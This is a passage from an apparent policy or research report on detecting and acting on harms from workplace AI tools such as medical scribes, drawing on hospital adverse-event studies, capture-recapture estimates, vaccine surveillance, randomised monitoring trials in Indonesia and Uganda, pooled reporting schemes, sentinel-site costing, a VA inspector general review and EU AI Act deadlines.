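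Pressure from an employer mostly works in the opposite direction, by suppressing findings. Early in the 2025 school year, the principal of Lawrence High School forbade the student newspaper to report on the lawsuit, according to The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025). The district's lawyer withdrew the order. Within hours, the students allege, a teacher warned the editor that the newspaper's adviser could face consequences at work if the story ran. The court has not yet tested that allegation. Kansas law protects student journalists, but few nurses or social workers have comparable protection if they want to publish something embarrassing about software their employer has bought.

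A team can reduce the pressure by agreeing on a right to publish before it starts, and by giving a copy of the data to a university or professional body that the employer does not control. Public records laws help only where the employer is a public body, and can be slow even then. The pupils needed a federal judge to enforce the law in their case. If employers suppress unfavourable reports more often than favourable ones, the published record will make AI systems look safer than they are.

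Both favourable and unfavourable claims are weaker without a comparison group. Recipients in Arkansas could compare their new hours with their old ones, and many had conditions that would never improve. But the state argued that nurses had been inconsistent, so a cut did not prove that the new figure was wrong. Running the same assessment through two versions of the formula gives much better evidence, because only the formula differs. Wong and colleagues similarly ran both sepsis models on the same patients.

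Many workplaces could copy this design. Before a hospital adopts an updated model, it can run the new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks. A team testing an AI scribe could use it in a randomly chosen half of visits, provided clients consent, and ask reviewers to compare the notes without knowing which ones AI had drafted. That would show whether the scribe makes more errors than social workers writing their own notes.

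A teacher using ClassQuest could give half the class the software's feedback along with the explanation, and the other half the explanation alone, then swap the groups for the next topic. With 12 pupils in each half, however, the test would reliably detect only a huge effect. Even if the expected rates of correct answers were 90% in one group and 50% in the other, a single comparison would be statistically significant at the usual threshold only about half the time. The teacher would need results from several classes that had run the same test.

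## Local and central monitoring compared in hospitals and public works

Hospital researchers have applied several methods of finding harm to the same patients and counted what each method caught. AI researchers have rarely done this. Economists have also randomly assigned villages and clinics to different kinds of monitoring. None of this work involves AI, but the methods it compares resemble the staff comments, telemetry and audits that can be used to monitor AI.

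### Three methods, one set of patients

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, examined 795 adult admissions from October 2004 at three large US hospitals, all with established safety programmes. They looked for physical harm from medical care in three ways:

- Voluntary reports that staff had filed.
- The Patient Safety Indicators, an automated scan of the diagnosis codes that a hospital records when a patient leaves.
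- The Global Trigger Tool, in which trained reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, search a patient's record for warning signs such as an antidote or an abnormal test result. They investigate each sign, and a doctor checks their conclusions.

At one hospital, a doctor-led team also read everything available about each patient, including earlier health records, so the researchers could estimate each method's sensitivity. The researchers also tested a second automated scan there that used many more codes than the first.

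| Method | Harmful events found, three hospitals | Share of harmed patients identified, one hospital | Share of unharmed patients wrongly flagged, one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Scan with more codes | Not tested at all three | 46.6% | 9.9% |
| Trigger tool | 354 | 94.9% | 0% |

The two automated scans used the same kind of data, but one identified eight times as many harmed patients as the other. It also raised more false alarms. Similarly, an AI vendor whose dashboard shows few harms may have useful data but search it for too few signs of harm.

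Classen and colleagues write that neither voluntary reports nor the indicators seemed better at catching severe events, but their counts are too small to settle the question. The indicators found four of the eight deaths, and none of the four voluntary reports concerned the mildest kind of harm.

The trigger tool's lead of 354 to 4 may be slightly overstated, but no plausible correction would close the gap. All the authors had ties to the institute that developed the tool, which also paid for part of the study. Their definition of harm included events that nobody could have prevented, which staff may not see as incidents to report. The tool also cannot find harm that left no trace in what staff wrote down.

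### Estimating what both methods missed

To estimate how many events two methods both missed, researchers need to know how many both found. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, by Baba-Akbari Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, gives that figure for 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital in early 2004. Five trained nurses screened the case notes against 18 criteria, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and three doctors examined the notes that met any of them. The researchers then looked up what staff had reported about the same patients. They counted any unintended event in a patient's care that harmed the patient or could have.

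The review found 303 incidents and the reporting system 54, with 33 in common, so the two methods together found 324. These counts are enough for a capture-recapture estimate, a technique that ecologists use to count animals. The review found 33 of the 54 reported incidents, or 61%. If it also found 61% of the incidents that nobody reported, then its 303 incidents were 61% of the true total. In general, if two methods find a and b events and share m, the estimated total is

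ab/m = (303 × 54)/33 ≈ 496

That would leave about 172 incidents that both methods missed.

The estimate assumes independence: an incident is equally likely to appear in the notes whether or not somebody reported it. This assumption often fails because some incidents, such as a fall that breaks a hip, are obvious to everyone and will probably appear in both the notes and the reports. This makes the overlap m too large and the estimate too low. But if staff who file a report write less in the notes, or if researchers fail to recognise two records of the same incident, m is too small and the estimate too high.

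Separate estimates for different kinds of incident illustrate the problem. For falls, the review found 48 and staff reported 29, with 25 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 56. The two methods together found 52 of these. For drug problems, the review found 19 and staff reported 7, with 2 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 67. The two methods together found only 24 of these, so they seem to miss a far larger share of drug problems than of falls. But the estimate for drug problems depends on an overlap of only two incidents, and one more shared incident would reduce it to about 44.

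Some incidents could not have appeared in both lists. Staff did not necessarily have to report infections or unplanned readmissions to this system, and they reported none. Among the kinds staff were always expected to report, the review found 118 incidents and staff reported 54, still with 33 in common, which gives an estimated total of 193. The review also found 185 incidents of other kinds. If it caught all of these, the hospital had about 378 incidents. If it caught only 61% of them, the total goes back up to 496.

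Anyone who tries this with an AI scribe needs at least one list from someone who does not rely on the doctor's attention, such as a reviewer who compares drafts with recordings. Suppose a set of drafts contains 1,000 errors and doctors notice 300. They correct 180 of these and comment on 30, and 18 errors appear in both lists. The formula gives (180 × 30)/18 = 300, which is only the number that doctors noticed. If the second list came instead from reviewers who found 500 of the 1,000 errors, including 90 of the 180 that doctors corrected, the formula would give (500 × 180)/90 = 1,000.

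### Trained reviewers and voluntary reporters

In the English hospital, the case-note review found all 136 incidents that harmed a patient, and staff had reported six of them. The reviewers were also nurses and doctors, but they had a list of things to look for, a fixed sample of patients and time set aside, while the reporters had to notice an incident on a busy ward and then choose to fill in a form. Doctors' sparse comments on AI scribes fit the same pattern.

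Low reporting therefore does not show that practitioners cannot detect harm, nor does the reviewers' success support using a comment box. A social work team that wants similar results needs to follow the reviewers' procedure, and its employer has to give it time to do so.

Structured review also has limits. When a second doctor reread 90 sets of notes, the two doctors agreed on 81, but agreement was easy because most sets contained no incident. Of the 32 sets in which at least one doctor saw an incident, both saw one in only 23. Staff also reported 21 minor incidents that the review missed, including four falls and five drug problems.

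### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

A few reports can be enough to start a proper study. In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In earlier trials, intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, had developed in five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. That difference could easily have been due to chance. By early July 1999, the national system for voluntary vaccine reports had received 15 reports of intussusception.

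Fifteen cases could have been a coincidence. Before the vaccine existed, about 51 in every 100,000 infants went to hospital with intussusception each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, so about 15 infants would have fallen ill by chance in the week after a dose. The reports described about a dozen infants who fell ill in that week. But officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention knew that voluntary reports are usually incomplete, and they advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it that October.

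The reports could not show how large the risk was. To measure it, Murphy and colleagues compared 429 infants who had had the condition with more than 1,700 who had not, and published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2001. The risk was about 20 times higher than usual three to 14 days after the first dose. This meant roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants, which no single clinic could have measured. The researchers could do this because they could find out which infants had received the vaccine and when. To study an AI scribe this way, researchers would also have to know which version was running.

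### Auditors and villagers on Indonesian roads

Finding a problem is of little use if nobody acts on it, and some randomised trials have tested whether monitoring changes what happens. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. He told a randomly chosen group that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Separately, he assigned some villages to receive hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where officials accounted for the money. Others received both the invitations and anonymous comment forms, and staff read out a summary of the comments at each meeting.

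The official accounts could not reveal theft, because each village had to account for all the money it received. So Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and measure the rock, sand and gravel. Other staff asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The difference between what the village said it had spent and what the road appeared to have cost was the missing money. (The engineers also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears without any theft.)

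About 28% of the money was missing in villages without the promised audit and 19% in villages with it. The invitations and comment forms reduced the missing share by only two or three percentage points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Attendance at the meetings rose by about 40% with the invitations, and villagers were more likely to raise corruption, but serious action, such as demanding money back, was rare.

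Villagers made a difference in two cases that these averages don't show. Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials accounted for most of the spending. Olken attributes this to workers having a personal reason to fight for unpaid wages, while everyone can leave it to someone else to pursue missing materials. Comment forms reduced missing spending by five to nine percentage points when schools handed them out, though not every version of that estimate was statistically significant. They had no effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out, probably because the heads gave them to people who would comment favourably.

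A companion paper, *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009), tests detection more directly by comparing the engineers' measurements with a survey of 3,691 villagers. When 10% more money was missing, villagers were only 0.8% more likely to suspect any corruption. They seemed able to spot inflated prices but not inflated quantities, and officials hid nearly all the theft by inflating quantities. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, although less money was missing there. Olken suggests that distrust may have led them to watch the project more closely.

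The auditors were not especially good at detecting wrongdoing either. They reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most concerned paperwork, such as missing receipts. The threat of an audit seems to have been what reduced the missing money, since villages already inspected during construction had no less money missing than those still waiting for their first inspection. Officials also found another way to benefit, which the auditors did not check for. Relatives of the person running the project were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it in audited villages.

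The auditors in this trial came to the village, inspected the road and read their findings aloud to a public meeting. This had little in common with monitoring through a dashboard, so the result is not a clear victory for central monitoring over local knowledge. The audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. The closest counterpart for an AI scribe would be an outside inspector who visits an office, compares drafts with recordings and tells the staff and clients about any problems.

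### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The results from Uganda conflict. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) tested a programme in 50 communities in which local organisations ran village meetings about the public clinic and helped residents hold its staff to account. A year later, residents were monitoring their clinics more. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, clinic visits were up 22% and deaths among children under five were down 33%. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) found that the improvements lasted. A cheaper version that encouraged participation but gave residents no information about staff performance had no effect on care or health.

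In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) report a larger trial modelled on the first, covering 187 health centres and 7,288 households. About half of the centres received the full programme. Residents and staff saw a report card that compared their centre with the district average. Each group drew up a plan, and the two groups then met to agree on what both would do. Organisers returned every six months.

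After 20 months, the quality of care and patients' satisfaction had each improved slightly, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. For example, centres in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. The programme had no measurable effect on visits, health or child deaths. Residents did not monitor the staff more closely, so the staff were probably responding to the programme itself. The improvement in care was nearly twice as large where local government health officials came to the meetings. Unlike the residents, those officials could discipline staff. But they chose whether to attend, so the difference may have had other causes.

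Raffler and colleagues think the two trials had different results mainly because Uganda had changed between them. In 2004, when the first began, 117 of every 1,000 children in the country died before the age of five. By 2014, when the second began, 59 did. Persuading parents to take sick children to a clinic can save lives when many of those children never see a nurse, but there is less to gain once most already go. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where 145 in 1,000 were dying, also reduced child deaths, while programmes in Indonesia and Tanzania, where death rates were lower, had no effect on health. Within the second Ugandan trial, deaths fell in the places where they had been most common at the start.

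This is plausible, but it depends on a handful of trials that also differed in other ways, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether a programme in India reduced child deaths. Chance may also be part of the explanation. A trial with 50 communities gives a much less precise estimate than one with 187 health centres, and a 33% fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a programme of meetings.

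Raffler and colleagues also discuss why residents did not apply more pressure. Residents had no real way to punish a nurse who neglected patients. They also couldn't easily tell neglect from a shortage of staff and drugs, because a report card shows poor results without showing who caused them.

### What carries over to AI

Apart from Olken's survey of villagers, these trials measured missing money, care and health rather than detection. Those outcomes depend on detection, but also on whether anyone with power responds. The Ugandan residents might have known exactly what was wrong with their clinic and still changed nothing. So the weak results for community monitoring are some evidence against just telling people about a problem and hoping they will put pressure on somebody, but they are not good evidence that local people fail to notice harm.

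The deterrent effect of audits applies only partly to AI scribes. Village officials knew that auditors were coming when they decided how much to steal. The prospect of a check does not reduce the number of symptoms a scribe invents, but its vendor may test an update more thoroughly if it expects an inspector to publish the results. The vendor may also concentrate on whatever the inspector measures, much as the Indonesian officials responded to audits by finding jobs for their relatives.

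The biggest difference is how quickly the thing under review changes. Olken's engineers could still measure a road after construction had finished, but if a vendor updates its scribe every month, the version that made an error may be gone before a review starts. The office therefore has to keep the recording, the draft and the version number, if clients agree and the law allows it.

Frequent updates also shrink the sample for each version of the scribe. Suppose a team checks 1,000 drafts over three months and finds no dangerous errors. If the scribe stayed the same throughout, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the true error rate. If the vendor updated it each month, only about 333 of those drafts came from the current version, and the limit rises to 0.9%. Capture-recapture has a similar problem because its two methods of finding errors must cover the same cases, as they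 did when Sari and colleagues applied both to the same admissions. If a team compares its review of March drafts with doctors' comments from April, few errors will match, and the formula will greatly overestimate the total.

A 20-month trial could evaluate a way of monitoring such a product, though not one version of it. Researchers could, for instance, compare offices that check 50 random drafts after every update with offices that rely on a comment box. The result would probably stay useful for longer than any single error rate. The Ugandan trials suggest it would not stay useful for ever, because a routine that catches many errors in a poor scribe may catch very few in a good one.

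## Combining findings from many workplaces

An office that checks 50 drafts after a monthly update and finds no errors can rule out only error rates above about 6%. Twenty offices that pool the same checks and also find no errors can rule out rates above 0.3%, provided they agree on what counts as an error and would notice every one. Pooling solves much of the problem of small samples, but somebody has to design the scheme, pay for it and act on the results.

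### Pooling individual reports

The approach that needs the fewest resources is to let people report problems as they meet them. Dai and colleagues proposed a version called "aggregated individual reporting" in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Each scheme covers one AI system, such as a particular medical scribe. Anyone the system affects can report, which for a scribe includes patients as well as staff. An administrator pools the reports as they arrive and acts when they show a pattern that meets a set condition.

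The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body. A developer knows when it changed the product and can change it again, but it can also ignore the results. An outside body can go to the press or to court, but it sees little beyond the reports and often depends on grants. A hospital that uses the system is somewhere between the two. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a hospital collects clinicians' comments along with the scribe's drafts and edits. If it finds that the scribe keeps making the same kind of medication error, it tells the vendor and issues guidance to its clinicians. One wrong dose would not trigger this response, so a hospital would also need a faster route for single errors that could kill someone.

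Dai and colleagues use older schemes to argue that pooling reports is important. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. By contrast, FairFare, which pools pay data from rideshare drivers, has influenced legislation. But pooling does not guarantee a response. The Mozilla Foundation collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching and found that the site's recommendations were disproportionately to blame, especially for people who did not speak English. YouTube never said whether it had changed its algorithm in response.

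According to Dai and colleagues, no scheme that meets their full definition is in mainstream use for AI. Such a scheme would have the weaknesses of voluntary reporting, including most users not reporting and organised campaigns of complaints.

### Incident databases and social media

Public incident databases already pool reports about many AI systems, mostly from the news. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025), Ledford tested whether a policymaker could use two of them to find harms to workers. The AI Incident Database held 721 incidents in August 2024 but had no filter for workers. Ledford searched its news reports for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", sorted the matching incidents by hand, and judged 57 to be about labour. The search terms were a poor substitute for a filter. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned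 33, of which 11 were relevant.

The other database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), did label workers as an affected group. It listed 600 such incidents in the United States over 19 months, but 35% were threats of future harm, and in arts and entertainment the share was 70%. Ledford warns that news coverage can make some industries look more affected than they are, citing the heavily reported Hollywood strikes as an example. The same bias would hide most errors by AI scribes, because a false sentence in a case file seldom makes the news.

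Social media can reveal problems that journalists have not covered. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a Google language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model identified 575,000 posts about AI harms and sorted them into 12 categories. Posts grieving for a discontinued AI companion rose sharply in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The researchers say that such changes were visible within days. But they built their categories after the events, using all 18 months of posts, so this does not show that the system would have flagged the changes at the time.

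To check the search, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Fifteen of the accepted posts were not about AI harm, and one of the rejected posts was. The paper reports that the model caught 97% of relevant posts, or 35 of the 36 in this sample. But in the full collection, rejected posts outnumbered accepted ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and caught only about 80%. A single missed post is too little evidence for a precise figure, but 97% is probably too high.

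Rowe and colleagues recommend the method for looking for harms, not for measuring how common they are. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and over 70% of the posts described harm to the person posting. Clients cannot post about AI writing part of their file if they don't know it happened, and social workers who know about it have a duty of confidentiality.

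### The cost of 20 sentinel sites

A more expensive option is to pay staff at a few workplaces to monitor closely on behalf of the rest. Public health agencies call these sentinel sites. For an AI scribe, 20 sites could each compare a random sample of 50 drafts a month with the recordings, using a shared protocol. A colleague at another site would recheck one draft in ten.

| Task | Assumption | Staff hours a month |
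|---|---|---|
| First review | 1,000 drafts at 30 minutes each | 500 |
| Second review | 100 drafts at 30 minutes each | 50 |
| Training, meetings and writing up | 5 hours at each site | 100 |
| Total | | 650 |

Each site would need 32.5 hours of work a month, or about one working day a week. At £30 an hour, the scheme would cost £19,500 a month, or £234,000 a year.

If dangerous errors occur in 1 draft in 270 and reviewers catch 80% of them, the reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a month. Over a year, they have the same chance if the errors occur in 1 draft in 3,200. To have that chance of finding at least two, the rates would have to be about 1 in 170 for a month and 1 in 2,000 for a year. These limits apply to errors in drafts. To count harms, the sites would also have to check which errors remained in the signed notes and what then happened to the clients.

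The calculation treats the drafts as independent, but drafts from one site tend to resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of drafts per site and ρ is the correlation between drafts at the same site. With 50 drafts per site and a correlation of only 0.02, the design effect is 1.98, so the 1,000 drafts would estimate the overall error rate about as precisely as 505 independent ones. Adding sites would therefore improve the estimate more than reviewing more drafts at each site.

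Sentinel sites are also likely to miss a fault confined to a few workplaces. If the vendor serves 2,000 clinics and the scribe garbles the dialect at one of them, 20 randomly chosen sites have a 1% chance of including that clinic. If the fault affects 100 clinics, the chance of including at least one of them is 64%. Other workplaces still need a way to report problems.

Automated checks like Fox and colleagues' cost under a dollar a note, compared with £19.50 here, but they tend to miss omissions. A vendor could run them on every draft it has permission to check and use the sentinel reviews to measure what the automated checks miss.

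### Shared questions and local ones

Sites can pool their counts only if they judge errors by the same standard, because a stricter or more lenient one can greatly change the error rate, as it did in Fox and colleagues' audit. But a protocol that fixes every question in advance will miss problems that nobody expected.

One compromise is to review 40 of each site's 50 cases under the shared protocol and let staff choose how to use the other ten. They might look only at visits with an interpreter, or ask clients to read their own notes. The lowest error rate the scheme could reliably detect in a month would rise from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 210, a modest loss of sensitivity. When a local inquiry finds something new, all 20 sites can add it to the protocol the following month.

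Technology companies face a similar choice when they ask users to look for harmful behaviour in their products, a practice known as user-engaged auditing. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine companies who had tried it. The interviewees wanted users to find what their own teams had overlooked, and some also wanted evidence to persuade colleagues to take fairness seriously. But users needed guidance on how to search, and too much guidance could lead them to repeat the team's blind spots. The interviewees also had trouble recruiting users with the relevant background, and met resistance within their companies because of concerns about bad publicity, legal risk and cost.

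Deng and colleagues warn that combining answers by majority vote can hide the bias an audit is meant to find. Pooled results should therefore always include separate figures for each site and client group.

Frequent model updates are a serious problem for any such scheme, but pooling helps because 20 sites can collect as much data in one month as a single site collects in 20. If updates come weekly, the sites can also keep a fixed set of recordings, with consent, and run each new version on them. Any consistent change in the drafts must then come from the software, though this test can find only the kinds of error that those recordings trigger.

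The work also takes time from people who already have too little. Rao and colleagues list the burden on users among the unsettled questions in AI monitoring. The best solution is to budget for the hours and release staff from other duties. Dai and colleagues mention paying for reports that prove correct, but sentinel reviewers should be paid by the hour, because a careful review that finds nothing is just as valuable for estimating a rate as one that finds a problem.

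Staff may also take part for months and see nothing change. To prevent this, an employer can commit in writing, before the first review, to what it will do about each result. It might agree to stop using the scribe for one type of visit if two sites find the same dangerous error in a month. The condition needs some thought, because if any two dangerous errors were enough, and such errors occurred in 1 draft in 1,000, the sites would meet it in about one month in five.

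### Who has to act on a finding

A large organisation can have a good reporting system and still have nobody checking the reports for problems involving AI. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. Its staff can enter patient information into two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and can copy the output into medical records. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026) warned that the health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks. The officials who introduced the tools had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety.

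The final report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Inspectors had searched the patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the form did not list AI as a possible cause and nothing in a patient's record showed whether AI had written it. Someone could have reported a wrong diagnosis without knowing that a chat tool had contributed. Neither document describes a patient harmed by the tools.

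The safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. The VA treated its AI scribe as "high-impact", which meant it had to be tested before use and monitored continuously. It did not treat the chat tools that way. Its AI leaders compared them to search engines, and one said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Yet of 135 prompts staff had shared with one another, 56 were for writing clinical notes.

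After the January warning, the VA gave the safety centre a seat on an AI committee and began work on an AI category for the form. It aims to carry out all three of the inspector general's recommendations by April 2027. So an outside body with authority got a response within months to a gap the safety centre had been unable to close on its own.

*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examines what gets an AI harm fixed, using 71 cases from the AI Incident Database in which an employer's or platform's AI had harmed its workers. It counts a case as fixed if the employer repaired the system, stopped using it or paid compensation. One table gives the share fixed as 26%, but other figures in the paper imply 33 of the 71 cases, or 46%.

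Workers who were hard to replace won a fix in six of the seven cases where they protested about software that managed them. For example, doctors in training at Stanford wrote an open letter after an algorithm allocated them only seven of 5,000 Covid vaccine doses. Workers without recognised expertise did best by going to court or to a regulator, which worked in seven of nine cases. (The paper's text gives 86% for this group, but its table gives 78%, which matches seven of nine.) In some cases involving experts, the employer ignored internal complaints until the press took them up.

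These numbers are small, and the database relies on news reports, so it omits most complaints that employers quietly settled or buried. The cases also concern harm to workers, not to the people they serve. But if workers without power need the law to get a problem fixed, clients who depend on a service probably need it even more.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act creates some duties to receive and pass on findings, mainly for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment and access to essential public services. Software that ranks applicants for benefits probably qualifies, but an AI scribe that only drafts notes may not.

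A 2026 amendment delayed much of this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready in time. The table lists the articles' main duties with the amended dates, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | In force, in a weaker form than before |
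| Monitor a high-risk system and tell its provider about risks and serious incidents (Article 26) | Deployers, such as councils and hospitals | Starts in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs in use (Article 72) | Providers | Formally in force since August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents to national authorities (Article 73) | Providers | Formally in force since August 2026 |

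The last two duties, in Articles 72 and 73, may have no practical effect until December 2027. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and these articles are in a later chapter. But both apply to high-risk systems, which are defined in Chapter III. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to monitor or report until the delay ends. That seems the more natural reading, though a court might disagree.

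For now, the Act does little to help a social worker who finds invented text in a draft get anyone to act on it. A council can fill this gap by contractually requiring its vendor to accept error reports, answer them by a deadline and announce each update. The amendment also allows deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to test for bias, so a council could check whether an AI scribe makes more mistakes with some groups of clients.

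### Connecting field findings with usage logs

A contract can also require the vendor to search its logs for problems that practitioners find. Suppose staff at one sentinel site notice that the scribe sometimes records an interpreter's own remarks as the client's. They send the vendor the drafts, the version number and a description of the visits. The vendor searches 100,000 interpreted sessions for edits that changed who said what, and finds 2,000 such edits.

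Practitioners then check random samples of the sessions the search found and those it did not. If 40 of 50 matches are real errors, the 2,000 matches contain about 1,600. If two of 200 other sessions contain the error, the search missed about 980 more. The scribe therefore makes this mistake in about 2.6% of interpreted sessions, and the search catches about 62% of cases. The estimate of missed errors is rough because it depends on only two drafts, but the vendor could not have made it from the logs alone, nor the site from its own cases.

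The vendor can also use logs to decide where to look next. If edits at one office fall by half after an update, the scribe may have improved, or staff may have stopped reading the drafts. Somebody has to compare drafts with recordings there and talk to the staff to find out which. Five of the 20 sentinel places could rotate among offices with unusual logs. The other 15 should go to randomly chosen offices, because a harm that leaves no trace in the logs won't make an office look unusual. Only those 15 should count towards the estimated error rate, since the vendor chose the other five for their unusual logs.
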